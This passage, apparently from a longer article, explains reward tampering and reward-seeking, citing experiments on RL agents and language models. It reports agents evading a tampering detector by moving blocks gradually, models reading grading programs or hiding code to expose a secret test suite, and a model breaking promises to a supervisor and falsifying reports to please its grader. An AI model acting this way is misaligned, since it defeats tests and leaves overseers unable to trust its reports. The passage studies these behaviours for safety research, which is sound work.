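| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

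The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain. Most of the improvement came from approval feedback, which removes the incentive to set up tampering for later. Decoupling reduced tampering further. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The proof does not cover an agent that can persuade its supervisor to approve specifically of tampering, because that corruption depends on what the supervisor is asked. The supervisor must also judge long-term consequences well. In the experiments, a neural network trained on the true rewards acted as the supervisor, and a person might be less accurate.

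These early experiments used agents that learned from scratch in simulated rooms. More recent evidence comes from language models, which are often graded by a program they may be able to find. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, report that partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 model looked for or read the grading program in up to a third of samples on some tests. They also cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the model hid code in its submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite.

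### Whether reward becomes the goal

An agent can tamper with its feedback without having reward as its goal. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes "reward-hacking", earning high reward through unintended actions, from "reward-seeking", working out what would earn high reward and acting on it. The boat that circles in CoastRunners is reward-hacking, though it has no concept of reward. A model can also be reward-seeking while behaving as intended, for example if it decides not to cheat on a test only because a grader might notice.

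Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training does not automatically make reward an agent's goal. Reward changes a network by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an example based on Turner's essay, in which an AI learns to grab trash whenever it detects some near the centre of its view. Reward strengthens this habit, but the habit is directed at trash rather than reward. If the AI never presses its reward button during training, reward never strengthens a habit of pressing it.

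An agent that came to value clean floors might work out that pressing the button would retrain it to value the button instead. It would then have a reason to leave the button alone. The realistic agent of Theorem 16 reasons the same way about its utility function, though here the values come from training.

Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) about agents whose world model is separate from their learned value function. The world model learns to predict what will happen, and the value function learns from past rewards. The agent chooses plans that its value function currently scores highly, so it could predict that wireheading would bring enormous reward and still reject it, much as a person may believe a drug would be intensely pleasurable and refuse it for fear of addiction. But if the agent tried wireheading by accident, the reward would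 train its value function to favour doing it again.

Byrnes's agent resembles one that uses current-reward-function optimisation, but with a learned value function in place of the reward function. Like that agent, it could protect mistaken values.

The opposing argument is that reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards, can score well under almost any reward function. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect training to reinforce it. Turner's obstacle is also easier for language models to overcome, because they can already reason about graders and don't have to stumble on a reward button. If this reasoning helps a model on some tasks, reward will strengthen it. Further training may not remove it, since a model that predicts the grader correctly gets the same reward as one that pursues its designers' intended goals.

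Both sides can agree that reward strengthens whatever computations produced it, but they disagree about which computations those will be. Experiments can help settle this question. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument that advanced agents would tamper with their reward also depends on the answer, because they assume an agent that tries to maximise reward.

### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

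If a model seeks reward, changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards should change its behaviour. Telling the model directly is an unreliable way to change those beliefs, because it may not believe the statement or may recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents about what the grader rewards.

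Each experiment used two copies of a model. One copy learned that the grader preferred some feature of computer code, such as double quotation marks, while another party, such as users, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking was the gap

(rate of the feature when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the feature when the other party prefers it).

The conflict is necessary because a model that learned only what the grader wanted might assume that users wanted the same thing and change its behaviour to please them.

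The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every case, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original model.

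They then examined four stages of one o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that they had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

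In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its task. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. These effects are large, but they come from a model that had not yet had safety training and was tested on a narrow range of tasks. The measure also cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal.

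*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, cites related findings by Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this could affect its behaviour. The paper treats these findings as evidence of awareness of graders, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

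The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The variety of the training may partly explain such differences. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 episodes, divided equally among 100 kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind of task can earn reward, and so be strengthened, at most 100 times, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn it up to 10,000 times. With only two kinds of task, each narrow habit could earn reward up to 5,000 times and would compete much better with the general one.

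*Physics of RL* studies this idea in a simple mathematical model, where sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the variety required by roughly the same factor. Developers usually vary the training tasks to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson from any one of them. If real models behave the same way, this practice could also encourage reward-seeking reasoning.

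Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring which pressures make some traits more common during training. The researchers tested it on different models and training set-ups. Such measurements could show whether varied training favours reward-seeking.

### Comparing trained systems with the theorems

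An experiment on a trained system can show whether the system resembles the agent that a theorem describes. It cannot refute the theorem, which states only what follows if an agent has a particular goal and plans in a particular way. In one respect, the late version of o3 resembles an agent that maximises received rewards, because its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. But Theorem 19 concerns an agent that adds up rewards over its whole future. A model that adapts to its grader within one coding task may be closer to the REALab agent that picked up a block only when one was within reach.

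None of these experiments tests whether a system uses the same beliefs to plan and to interpret feedback, as Theorem 27 requires. Researchers could test this by letting a model write some of the feedback it later reads, with a clear record of which messages it wrote. An integrated Bayesian agent would learn nothing about its user's wishes from its own messages. If reading them made the model more confident about those wishes, it would have the same weakness as the credulous robot.
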